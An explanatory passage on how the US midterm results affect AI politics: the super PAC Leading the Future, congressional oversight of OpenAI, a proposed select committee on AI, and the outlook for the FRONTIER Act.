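Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. This was a defeat for MAGA Inc. but not necessarily for the AI industry, because Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties and may have helped many members of the new Democratic majority.

The midterm result cannot be read as a verdict on Trump's technology ties. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters had the economy and a war with Iran to consider as well as AI.

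Criticism of AI money may have contributed to Greg Brockman's decision to stop donating to Leading the Future, but he made it in June, before the break-ins became public.

The elections matter most because they decide who controls the committees. Since August, Gregorio Casar and the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee have had to rely on letters to OpenAI, which the company could answer late or incompletely. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is now in line to chair it and could call hearings on AI.

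In September, Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, a temporary panel devoted to the subject, if they won the House, Solender reported. Lieu's proposal concerned AI in general, and Solender did not mention donations or appointments as part of it. A bipartisan panel might also avoid those subjects, since Republicans would have little reason to investigate the president's donors and some Democrats would not welcome questions about their own.

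The change of majority does not guarantee that the FRONTIER Act will become law. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless this one is enacted before 3 January 2027, Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce it in a House led by a party many of whose members reject its limits on state laws. Trump could also veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
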